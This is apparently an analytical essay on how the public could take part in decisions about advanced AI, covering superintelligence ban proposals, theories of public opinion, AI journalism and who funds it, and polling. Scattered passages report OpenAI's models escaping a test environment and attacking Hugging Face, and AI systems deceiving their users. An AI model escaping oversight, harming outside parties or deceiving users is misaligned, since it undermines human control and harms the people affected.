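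It is also unclear what people are rejecting. The statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release refers to "most" tasks, a level AI could reach much sooner. ControlAI has used both "more intelligent than all of humanity combined" and "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation".

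Legislators have to be more specific. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. People who told pollsters they opposed superintelligence may not have meant the chatbots they use at work.

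The public buy-in condition therefore does require a process, although nobody would need the result while the ban lasted. Suppose that in 2030 most researchers judge a particular design safe and a poll finds 58% of the public in favour of building it. Supporters would call that strong buy-in and opponents would disagree. Companies could also advertise until the figure rose. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it build the technology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) A deliberative poll would be harder to sway with advertising, because participants would also hear from the other side. Both camps would do well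 to agree on the test before either knows which one would favour it.

Campaigners have a good argument for banning superintelligence before holding a public process, since a consultation would be little use if someone built superintelligence while it was going on. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". But the ban's own terms would still require a way to find out what the public thinks.

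Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that the ban could work. He argues that enforcing it worldwide would take a global body with enormous power, and he can't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". But legislators eventually had to choose an age, and here they would have to choose a measure of buy-in. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's conditions. If none has, a ban without an agreed test might never end.

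### Leave it to experts and elected governments

The argument that the public can't master such questions is much older than AI. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens know most of the world at second hand and respond to "the pictures in our heads", which come from newspapers, habit and stereotypes. He wanted independent experts to supply officials with facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he gave up on the idea that voters could direct policy. Democratic theory seemed to assume an "omnicompetent" citizen with an informed opinion on everything. Lippmann followed public affairs for a living and admitted that even he fell short of this.

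Lippmann still gave the public a role when the people in charge of a matter cannot settle it. Outsiders can then support one side or the other, judging by simple signs such as who obeys agreed rules and who submits to an inquiry. A voter who does not understand how OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment can still notice whether OpenAI lets outsiders investigate. Similarly, Lippmann valued public debate because it would help the audience recognise who was arguing out of self-interest, even if it did not clarify the problem.

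The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but not the conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as everyone whom other people's dealings affect indirectly but seriously enough to require some control over the effects. By that definition, a translator who loses her work to Claude belongs to a public even if she has never bought anything from Anthropic. Dewey compared such people to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, although the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought experts who stop listening to the people affected become a class with interests of its own. His remedy was better methods of discussion, so that ordinary people could judge what expert knowledge meant for their common concerns without having to produce it themselves.

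A citizens' assembly answers part of Lippmann's objection, since its members can study one question for months and need no opinion on anything else. But everyone outside the assembly is still in roughly the position Lippmann described. They have no time to check its reasoning, so they must decide whether to trust it.

Recent AI experts have tended to give the public even less to do than Lippmann did. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company in a race to superintelligence. The public learns that the company's latest model may be dangerous when an insider leaks a memo to the press. There is an outcry, but a small committee of managers and government officials makes the most important decision in the story, whether to slow down, without asking voters. The scenario has two endings, depending on their choice. Landemore objects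 that it treats the public as a population for elites to protect. This is a fair description of the plot, but the forecasters were predicting events, not recommending them, and they invited readers to argue with the scenario.

In the economists' statement of July 2026, "We Must Act Now", the signatories call for work on the economics of transformative AI and on "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, 2026), but, as Landemore noted, they give the public no part in it. In their defence, the statement is four sentences long, and elected policymakers do answer to voters. But some of the signatories envisage large changes. One organiser, Ajay Agrawal, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that the outcome depends on how "we choose to re-architect our political and economic systems", and it would be odd to redesign a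 political system without asking the people who live under it.

The organisers are open about how little they know. Tom Cunningham, one of the four, says that "we are driving in the fog", which Lichtenberg (2026) takes as an admission that the profession doesn't know what to expect. Lippmann could reply that the public knows no more and has less practice at making such decisions. Still, if nobody can forecast the effects, the decision depends more on how much risk people will accept and how they want to share the gains, and economists have no special authority on either. Some of them also have ties to the AI companies. Another organiser, Anton Korinek, is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

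The best argument for leaving the decision to elected government holds even if experts don't know the answer. Voters can dismiss a minister who chooses badly, but not the members of a citizens' assembly. The British government, for example, turned down the proposed ban on superintelligence, and voters can punish it for that at the next election. Parliaments can also pass binding laws, call witnesses and weigh AI against other priorities such as hospitals and defence.

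This works only if politicians know what they are deciding and hear from more than one side. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive their users were not programmed to do so. lgonza and the co-author counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at Britain's science and technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with almost nine industry voices for every voice from outside industry. The people who live with the effects of policy, Dewey's shoe-wearers, were rarely at these meetings. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, though, and the count does not show whether the meetings changed any policy.

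### Let markets and the race set the pace

In September 2026 the podcast *All-In*, hosted by four venture capitalists, devoted an episode to the question "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" (a psyop, or psychological operation, is organised manipulation). Three days earlier Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. David Sacks, one of the hosts, asked "what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?" and called the warning "all just vibes", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*. Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon was part of a broad effort to sink the AI industry, and Sacks said, "The end goal here is to create a federal department of AI."

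Sacks was right to ask for evidence, since outsiders can learn little from a researcher's fear of a danger they cannot examine. He was also right that some people wanted a department of AI: Sanders and Casar proposed one later that month, and employees of several AI companies endorsed their bill. But they acted openly, through a bill that Congress could reject. Accelerationists organise too. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two political committees to unseat politicians they thought too unfriendly to AI. Neither side's political activity shows whether the danger is real.

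Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a fuller account of why people might exaggerate in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared the fear of AI to earlier moral panics and drew on a story about American Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they could profit from selling alcohol illegally. He thought the heads of large AI companies might similarly encourage sincere worriers in the hope of regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. A similar suspicion may explain why an accelerationist could sign a statement that accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Andreessen also has a financial interest in the debate, since his firm has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups.

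Marc Andreessen's best argument is that delay also has victims. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody had held the AI back. Suppose that AI will lead to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. If the drug arrived a year late, 100,000 more people would die. Nobody knows who they would be, so no relatives would come to a public hearing to object. Companies have a reason to consider these people, since they are future customers. Markets can also respond to dangers. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a host of the business show *TBPN*, which OpenAI owns, said that wherever there is fear there is "an opportunity for commercial solutions".

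Markets do this less well when the victim is not a customer, as was the case with Hugging Face when OpenAI ran its test. Courts can make a company pay for such harm, and Sacks has reminded Anthropic and OpenAI of their liability. But a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the average cost to the world is $1 trillion, but the average cost to the owners is at most $10 billion (1% of the company's value). The owners may therefore go ahead even if the world would be better off waiting. The accelerationists' case is much stronger for small harms, which a company can pay for in full.

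President Trump's argument is about competition with China. "America is going to win it," he said of the AI race in July 2025, and in an order against state AI laws that December he wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". On this view, if China got the most powerful AI first, its government would set the terms, and an American assembly's recommendations would matter very little. Every month Americans spent on consultation would give China more time to get there first. Trump can add that voters knew his opinion of regulation when they elected him.

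Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, replies that neither country wins if it builds something much smarter than itself that it can't control. Andreessen would say that this misunderstands AI, which he described as code that people own and control, with no wish to kill anyone. But the race with China is an argument against public debate only where the debate would slow development, so even someone who agrees with Andreessen and Trump about the race has a reason to consult the public on other matters. Citizens could spend six months deciding how soon a company must report an escaped model, or what values a chatbot should have, while the company went on training its next model.

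### What each view depends on

The campaigners are right that no new public process is needed if people would still reject superintelligence after hearing the best case for it, and if legislators would ban roughly what people reject. Governments would also have to give way to pressure before companies build it. ControlAI has shown that many legislators will sign a statement, but the British government has refused the ban, and the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

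Relying on experts and elected governments works only if officials learn of key decisions while they can still change them. Even a wise and well-advised legislature can do nothing about a choice that a company makes in private. Officials also need to hear from people who are affected by AI but have no lobbyist, or to understand those people's interests without hearing from them.

The accelerationists are right only if any serious harm from AI starts small enough for customers and courts to correct, or if slowing down is more dangerous than going on. The argument about China also requires that China would build what America chose not to. Sacks has asked for evidence that the danger is greater than he thinks. If such evidence exists, most of it is probably inside the AI companies, and someone would have to disclose it before he could weigh it.

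## The case for putting journalism first, and doubts about its independence

Advocates of journalism think reporting has to come before any assembly or law, because a parliament or a citizens' assembly would need the same evidence that Sacks wants to see. Suppose 150 citizens spend six months deciding whether companies may let AI systems design their own successors. If one company hands most of its research to its models in the second month and nobody outside notices, the question will be out of date before the citizens answer it.

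This argument is strongest for decisions that depend on inside information, such as whether a particular model is safe to release. It is weaker for questions about values, which people can discuss without knowing what AI laboratories are currently doing. But reporting can also start sooner, because an editor can assign someone to a story tomorrow, whereas an assembly first needs a sponsor, a budget and a lottery to choose its members.

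### Hashim's appeal to newsrooms

In *The media reckons with AGI*, published in December 2024, Shakeel Hashim urged other journalists not to repeat their mistake with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. For decades afterwards, Hashim writes, reporters treated it as a dispute between two sides and failed to take the scientific consensus seriously. He feared they were about to do the same with AGI. Most journalists assumed that executives talked about human-level AI to sell their products, while many people inside the companies sincerely expected to build it within two years.

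Hashim asked newsrooms to stop dismissing talk of AGI as a marketing stunt, to expand their AI coverage, and to examine what a world with AGI would be like, including how the police and the military might use it. He wanted a "public, democratic conversation". He thought that almost everyone who took the prospect seriously worked for an AI company, which left the companies free to decide for everybody else.

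Events have supported Hashim on one point. A journalist who assumed in 2024 that the executives were bluffing would have been poorly prepared for 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and Amodei wrote that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. But the comparison with climate change is less useful as a guide for reporters. Hansen testified in public, and any reporter could ask other scientists to check his data. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies, so even an open-minded reporter needs insiders to talk. Hashim is also too sure about the damage done by poor climate coverage. He writes that it "undoubtedly" made the public and policymakers take the issue less seriously, but oil companies and the cost of cutting emissions would probably have slowed governments whatever the newspapers printed.

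### From a news story to a decision

*The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay from early 2025, gives examples of reporting that may have had an effect. It appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a grave danger. The essay's author had just joined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters and pays for them to work in newsrooms. Hashim was Tarbell's grants director when he wrote his appeal. Both writers disclosed their ties to Tarbell in their pieces.

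For a story to influence a decision, a reporter must find something out, the right people must notice, and somebody with power must act differently as a result. The essay's first example is Euractiv, a news outlet that covers European politics. When EU legislators negotiated the AI Act, they had to decide whether it should cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The essay credits Euractiv's detailed coverage with helping policymakers understand why the Act should cover these models, and adds that this "may have played a key role in shaping the final text".

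Euractiv did follow the negotiations closely, and the negotiators probably noticed, since people who make EU law tend to read the outlets that cover it, though the essay names no such reader. The coverage's effect on the law is a guess. The final Act does regulate general-purpose models, but legislators could have decided on that without Euractiv, because ChatGPT came out in the middle of the negotiations and showed them what such models could do. In a footnote, the author concedes that the claim rests on what Tarbell had heard "anecdotally". Better evidence would be a negotiator who remembers changing an amendment because of an article, or a draft that changed soon after Euractiv raised a point that nobody else was making.

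The essay's firmer examples concern smaller decisions. The technology site 404 Media reported that an AI platform was generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography", and a cloud computing provider then stopped working with the platform. OpenAI promptly changed its non-disclosure agreements after Vox wrote about them. In both cases a company was embarrassed about one practice and could end it at little expense. Slowing work on a profitable model would cost far more, so a single embarrassing story is unlikely to make a company do it.

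Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay in the Financial Times on the race to "God-like AI" came closer to influencing a key decision, as it reportedly helped create the political will for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. It was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. But Hogarth was an investor arguing a case, and the government later made him the taskforce's chairman, so ministers may have been listening to him more than to the newspaper.

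Reporters have a better record of exposing harm that has already happened. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point to the Dutch child benefit scandal and to COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. They value journalists because journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, can publish findings that conflict with the company's goals. But in both cases, officials had adopted the software long before the public heard what was wrong with it.

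Few reporters are available to do better. Hashim estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and another 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell's own fellows. There are probably more now, but *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter by AI company employees, has more than ten times as many signatories as Hashim's total, so each reporter has many insiders to get to know.

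### Whose views reach the news

More reporters would add little to the debate if they mostly passed on what powerful people were already saying. W. Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis, proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), holds that leading American news organisations adjust, or "index", the range of views they report to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. Outside critics get coverage when officials disagree, but largely disappear from the news when officials agree, even if most of the public is on the critics' side. Bennett thought this was unplanned, and that indexing gave editors a quick rule for deciding what counted as news, which they could defend as respect for elected representatives.

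Bennett tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of American aid to the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Of 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies, and only 139 from Americans outside government. Polls showed steady public opposition to the policy, averaging almost 60%, but the paper's 1,860 news stories mentioned polls just 30 times.

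The most telling period was the spring and summer of 1986, when resistance in Congress collapsed after the White House accused its opponents there of being soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19% of the opinions in the paper to 5%. Opposition on the opinion pages fell too, although Bennett thought the White House's tactics gave the paper more reason than ever to object. Across the study's 17 periods, the correlation between the two kinds of opposition was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure (1 would be a perfect match).

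That is strong evidence about one newspaper and one policy. Archetti, in *Unamerican Views*, compared elite newspapers' coverage of the 11 September attacks in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan, and concluded that the indexing hypothesis does not apply outside America. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of the Libya crisis listed by the Cline Center, found that even in America, journalists seemed to look for foreign critics when they wanted opinions contrary to the dominant policy.

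Bennett wrote about governments, but companies make many of the key decisions about AI, so applying his hypothesis to AI would mean counting their executives as officials. It would then predict little coverage of a slowdown while executives and politicians all favoured speed, and a great deal once Amodei and Sacks were arguing in public. This fits 2026 fairly well, although any theory would predict coverage of the attack on Hugging Face. It also fits Hashim's complaint about climate coverage, since politicians still disagreed about warming long after most scientists had come to agree.

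If indexing does apply to AI, reporters would be unlikely to start the debate. They would tend to cover a decision only after insiders had begun to disagree about it, which may be shortly before it is made. But if a few employees dissented in public, reporters could also begin to cover critics who have been making the same point for years.

Andy Lee Roth (2026) argues in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* that news outlets present AI as a race between companies or countries and leave the public as bystanders, who can only start using AI or get left behind. His main example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. According to Roth, reporters wrote that the trial would "shape the future", but not whose future was at stake. He borrows journalism professor Jay Rosen's rule to report "not the odds, but the stakes".

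A reporter could cover a hearing in the OpenAI trial by asking what people stood to gain or lose when a charity that had promised to benefit "all of humanity" set up a for-profit company. The trial is also a contest, and it matters who controls OpenAI.

Counts of who gets quoted give Roth some support. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from late 2020 to late 2022. Scientists and business people were both prominent, and journalists supplied much of the context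 themselves, but ethical questions got relatively little space.

The choice of sources also seems to affect the tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, 2026) analysed 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. It found the coverage generally cautious, but more positive where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. According to Corvinus University, the articles date from the year before generative AI took off, so they are weak evidence of how the same newspapers treat Anthropic or OpenAI today.

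### Too much doom or too little

James O'Sullivan of University College Cork makes a more radical complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which Noema published in December 2025. He thinks talk of superintelligence is itself a strategy for power. By warning of a catastrophe that they claim only they can prevent, AI executives make themselves seem indispensable and turn attention away from what their products already do. Journalists help by treating each new model as a step towards AGI, often on the word of the company that built it. He writes that they and others neglect warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by an algorithm, and people who watch videos of child abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter out such material.

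His remedies include giving citizens' assemblies real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or predictive policing. That puts him closer to Landemore than to Hashim, who wanted more reporting on AGI.

Like Andreessen, O'Sullivan suspects the executives' motives, but those motives don't show whether the danger is real. He called superintelligence "theoretical" and the suffering of workers "actual", though loss of control over an AI system has also happened, at least briefly, when OpenAI's models escaped. He also wrote that executives use the danger to avoid democratic oversight. This fits some of them, but in September Amodei and Altman cited the danger as a reason to let in outside evaluators.

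Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the opposite complaint, that journalists have frightened people with stories about extinction. Its author, who also wrote *The Techlash*, a book about the backlash against technology companies, cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Fear attracts readers, and a Guardian writer reported that his article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

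These critics can't all be right about the same coverage. Hashim thinks reporters dismiss AGI, O'Sullivan thinks they promote it, and the Freethink article describes them as panicking about it. Finding out which is most common requires counting articles, which several researchers have done.

In the most recent count, *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 news articles from across 2025 and kept the 498 that clearly connected AI to a Danish company. From the headlines and subheadings, they judged 47% to be positive in tone, 32% neutral and 21% negative. A third of the articles were mainly about companies' strategy and positioning, and very few were about companies that did not use AI. Coverage was more positive in the trade press than in the national news media, which also ran more stories about employees and regulation.

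A Danish reader in 2025 was more than twice as likely to see good news as bad about AI in business. But the sample leaves out articles about foreign companies unless a Danish one was also involved, so it can't show how the Danish press treated the companies that build frontier models. The three researchers are journalists, and the foundation Industriens Fond supported the programme they worked in. They still recommend that reporters test companies' promises in practice.

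Allaham and colleagues studied coverage of AI's risks in a much larger sample of 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and to sort the harmful effects into types. From January 2022 to October 2024, socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage, which suggests that reporters have not neglected present harms as badly as O'Sullivan fears. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered those risks most, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI. The researchers could only collect articles that were free to read, so coverage in subscription newspapers such as the Financial Times may differ.

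Older and smaller studies had similar findings. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Williams (2025) read 300 articles from three leading American newspapers in 2024 and found that the fears they covered were mainly about problems such as disinformation and lost jobs. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most about generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

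The wave of doom-laden reporting that Freethink describes seems to have been real in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, but it is not typical of AI coverage before or since. Most articles treat AI as a business story or report its more familiar harms, and Hashim could fairly say that this leaves little room for the key decisions. All of these studies stop before the summer of 2026. A count of articles from that autumn could show how many mentioned a decision that was still open, and how many quoted someone it would affect.

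### Who pays the reporters

The Freethink article also says journalists should tell readers who funds the people warning about AI. It names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and points out that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Some of the same donors fund journalism, which led to a dispute in late 2025.

NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC, less about the reporting than about who had paid for it. The reporter was a fellow paid by Tarbell, whose donors included the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

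The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* sets out the case against Tarbell. Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which manages Moskovitz's giving. The Future of Life Institute and another fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The number of fellows grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so a donor's money can keep a reporter on AI while reporters on other subjects lose their jobs.

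The Examiner also reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. This is weak evidence that funding influenced their coverage, because the review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also cover such topics, including deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm. A fairer test would compare fellows with unfunded colleagues at the same newspapers.

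Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and called it "telling" that OpenAI attacked the funding instead of addressing the facts. People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors should hesitate to take reporters from an outside organization with a point of view.

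OpenAI gave no reason to think the story was wrong, but readers were entitled to know about the funding when NBC first published it. Tani adds that Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which may also interest readers of a critical story about OpenAI.

In spring 2026 OpenAI went much further and bought *TBPN*, a daily programme on which two hosts interview technology leaders. It paid more than $100 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* gives the show's average audience as about 70,000 per episode and its 2025 advertising revenue as roughly $5 million. OpenAI therefore paid at least 20 times a year's advertising revenue, and it planned to close the advertising business. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep control of their guests and content, and Altman wrote, "I don't expect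 them to go any easier on us." But the hosts report to OpenAI's head of communications and are also meant to help with marketing.

It is hard to tell whether the purchase has changed what the hosts say. One of them treated the Hugging Face attack as a business opportunity, but podcasters whose shows OpenAI does not own were also relaxed about it. Dwarkesh Patel, who has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, compared the way the AI agents had organised themselves to Philip of Macedon assembling his army. Hosts who already admire the industry may talk this way without being told to by an owner.

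OpenAI also gives money to journalism it does not own. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports that OpenAI will give the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms, another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. In the first round, from 2023, 31 newsrooms received grants, and they have used AI for tasks such as fundraising, translation and data analysis. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two journalism schools, at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. It had already helped launch an initiative at New York University that studies ethics in journalism, including the use of AI.

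Publishers have commercial ties to AI companies as well. Some sell OpenAI the right to use their articles. Axios has such a deal, under which OpenAI helped to pay for its expansion into Pittsburgh, Kansas City and other places. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A publisher that licenses its articles to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, while one that is suing would gain if OpenAI lost the case. Readers would want to know about these interests, even though they don't make an article wrong.

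It helps to ask the same thing of each arrangement: who can dismiss the reporter, and what does the audience learn about the money?

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the reporter | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellow at NBC | NBC can end the placement, but Tarbell pays the salary | NBC added a note after OpenAI complained |
| *TBPN* | OpenAI | OpenAI announced that it owns the show |
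| Axios, with OpenAI funding | Axios | A note under its article on OpenAI's grants |
| Local newsroom with an OpenAI grant | The newsroom | OpenAI announces the programme, but a single article may not mention it |
| Newspaper suing OpenAI | The newspaper | The lawsuit is public, but a single article may not mention it |

*TBPN* is the least independent, since OpenAI can replace the hosts at any time. A newsroom can also drop a Tarbell fellow. Semafor, where Tani works, ended its agreement after several weeks and published nothing the fellow had written.

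But a funder can influence journalism without firing anyone. It can decline to renew a grant, and an editor who depends on the money may think of that before assigning a story. It also chooses what to pay for. Tarbell pays for reporting on AI, so newspapers print more of it, while OpenAI pays mainly for newsrooms to use AI, which makes reporters familiar with its products but gives them no extra time to investigate the company. The companies can also spend far more than their critics. Google alone has given journalism projects hundreds of millions of dollars in the past decade, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026). Its author, who runs a research centre on digital journalism, worries that newsrooms are signing AI deals with little foresight.

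Neutral judges are also hard to find. When Tani asked a leading media ethics expert about the Tarbell fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Whether the audience believes it

Good reporting can't inform a debate if people don't believe it. Vestergaard and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 12,000 people in six countries, in which 39% said that using AI makes journalism less credible. OpenAI's grants encourage journalists to use AI, so they could reduce readers' trust in a local newspaper even if nobody at OpenAI interferes.

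However, trust in journalism about AI differs from trust in journalism made with AI. Someone may dislike machine-written articles and still believe a reporter who reveals that a model has escaped. Pollsters could measure trust in reporting about AI by showing people the same article about OpenAI and telling only some of them that one of the company's critics had helped pay for it. If knowing this made people much less likely to believe an accurate story, editors would have a reason to refuse such money, but they would also be tempted to hide it.

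Some people may be turning to chatbots, which are less independent than journalism. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) describes a small study from January 2026 by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but saw chatbots as "neutral". The chatbots' frequent factual errors did not change their minds. The study is too small to show how common this view is. But a person who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI is developing AI too fast relies on a source that OpenAI can retrain at any time, and the answer may not mention that OpenAI owns ChatGPT.

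## What surveys show about the AI future people want

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence rely heavily on polls. If people have already rejected the technology, as the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre says, governments need only carry out their wishes, and a citizens' assembly would waste time. If people's answers are vague or change with the question, assemblies are more useful, and Lippmann's argument for asking less of voters is stronger. President Trump's argument about China would be weaker if polls showed that American voters were willing to give up some of the country's lead.

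News reports often fail to distinguish between how much people worry about AI, which policies they prefer, how much priority they give the issue, and what they would give up for those policies. A retired driver in Ohio might fear AI and want the government to test it, but vote based on petrol prices and oppose testing if it delayed a treatment his wife needed. He could sincerely hold all four views, so a senator who knew only about his fear would misjudge him.

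### How worried Americans are

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The poll's headline combines these into 73%. But people can be somewhat concerned about a risk without wanting anything done about it, so the 38% is a better measure of alarm. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence talk mostly about loss of control, the less common of these two fears.

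Broader questions also get more negative answers than positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found this in all of them. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for are sometimes badly wrong. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

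How far negative views outnumber positive ones depends on the question. The table compares Pew's June figures, which Roser reports, with figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Quinnipiac's September poll and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026).

| Pollster | What people judged | Positive | In between | Negative |
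|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Ipsos | AI's effect on society today | 10% | More than half | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives | 34% | Not offered | 53% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Two statements: that AI in science and technology will make the average person's life better, and that it will make it worse (shares who at least somewhat agree) | 45% | – | 35% |

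Quinnipiac's question offered no middle answer, and its positive share was 25 points higher than Pew's, while its negative share was one point higher. Many people who choose a middle answer may therefore lean towards AI, although the two questions also differ in other ways. In the Wisconsin survey, more people expected AI in science to improve ordinary lives than to worsen them, which is an exception to the claim in Roser's title. Nearly 70% still expected harmful side effects.

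People also distinguish between uses of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. For personal privacy, 6% expected it to be good and 69% expected it to be bad. "Americans fear AI" is a true summary, but a legislator who read only that would not know that most Americans welcome AI's use in medical research, which is one of the things AI companies promise.

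### What Americans want done

Majorities want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed a random sample of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the AP's report in Fortune, adds that 27% said the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Among Republicans, 54% said AI was developing too quickly, though the Republican president opposes a slowdown.

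An earlier survey in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* had nearly the same result. It asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development, and 60% answered too quickly, 30% about right and 6% too slowly. But the two polls disagree about age. In the Fox poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast, while the AP found more concern among the young. A politician who used only one of these polls to decide which age group to target could easily choose the wrong one.

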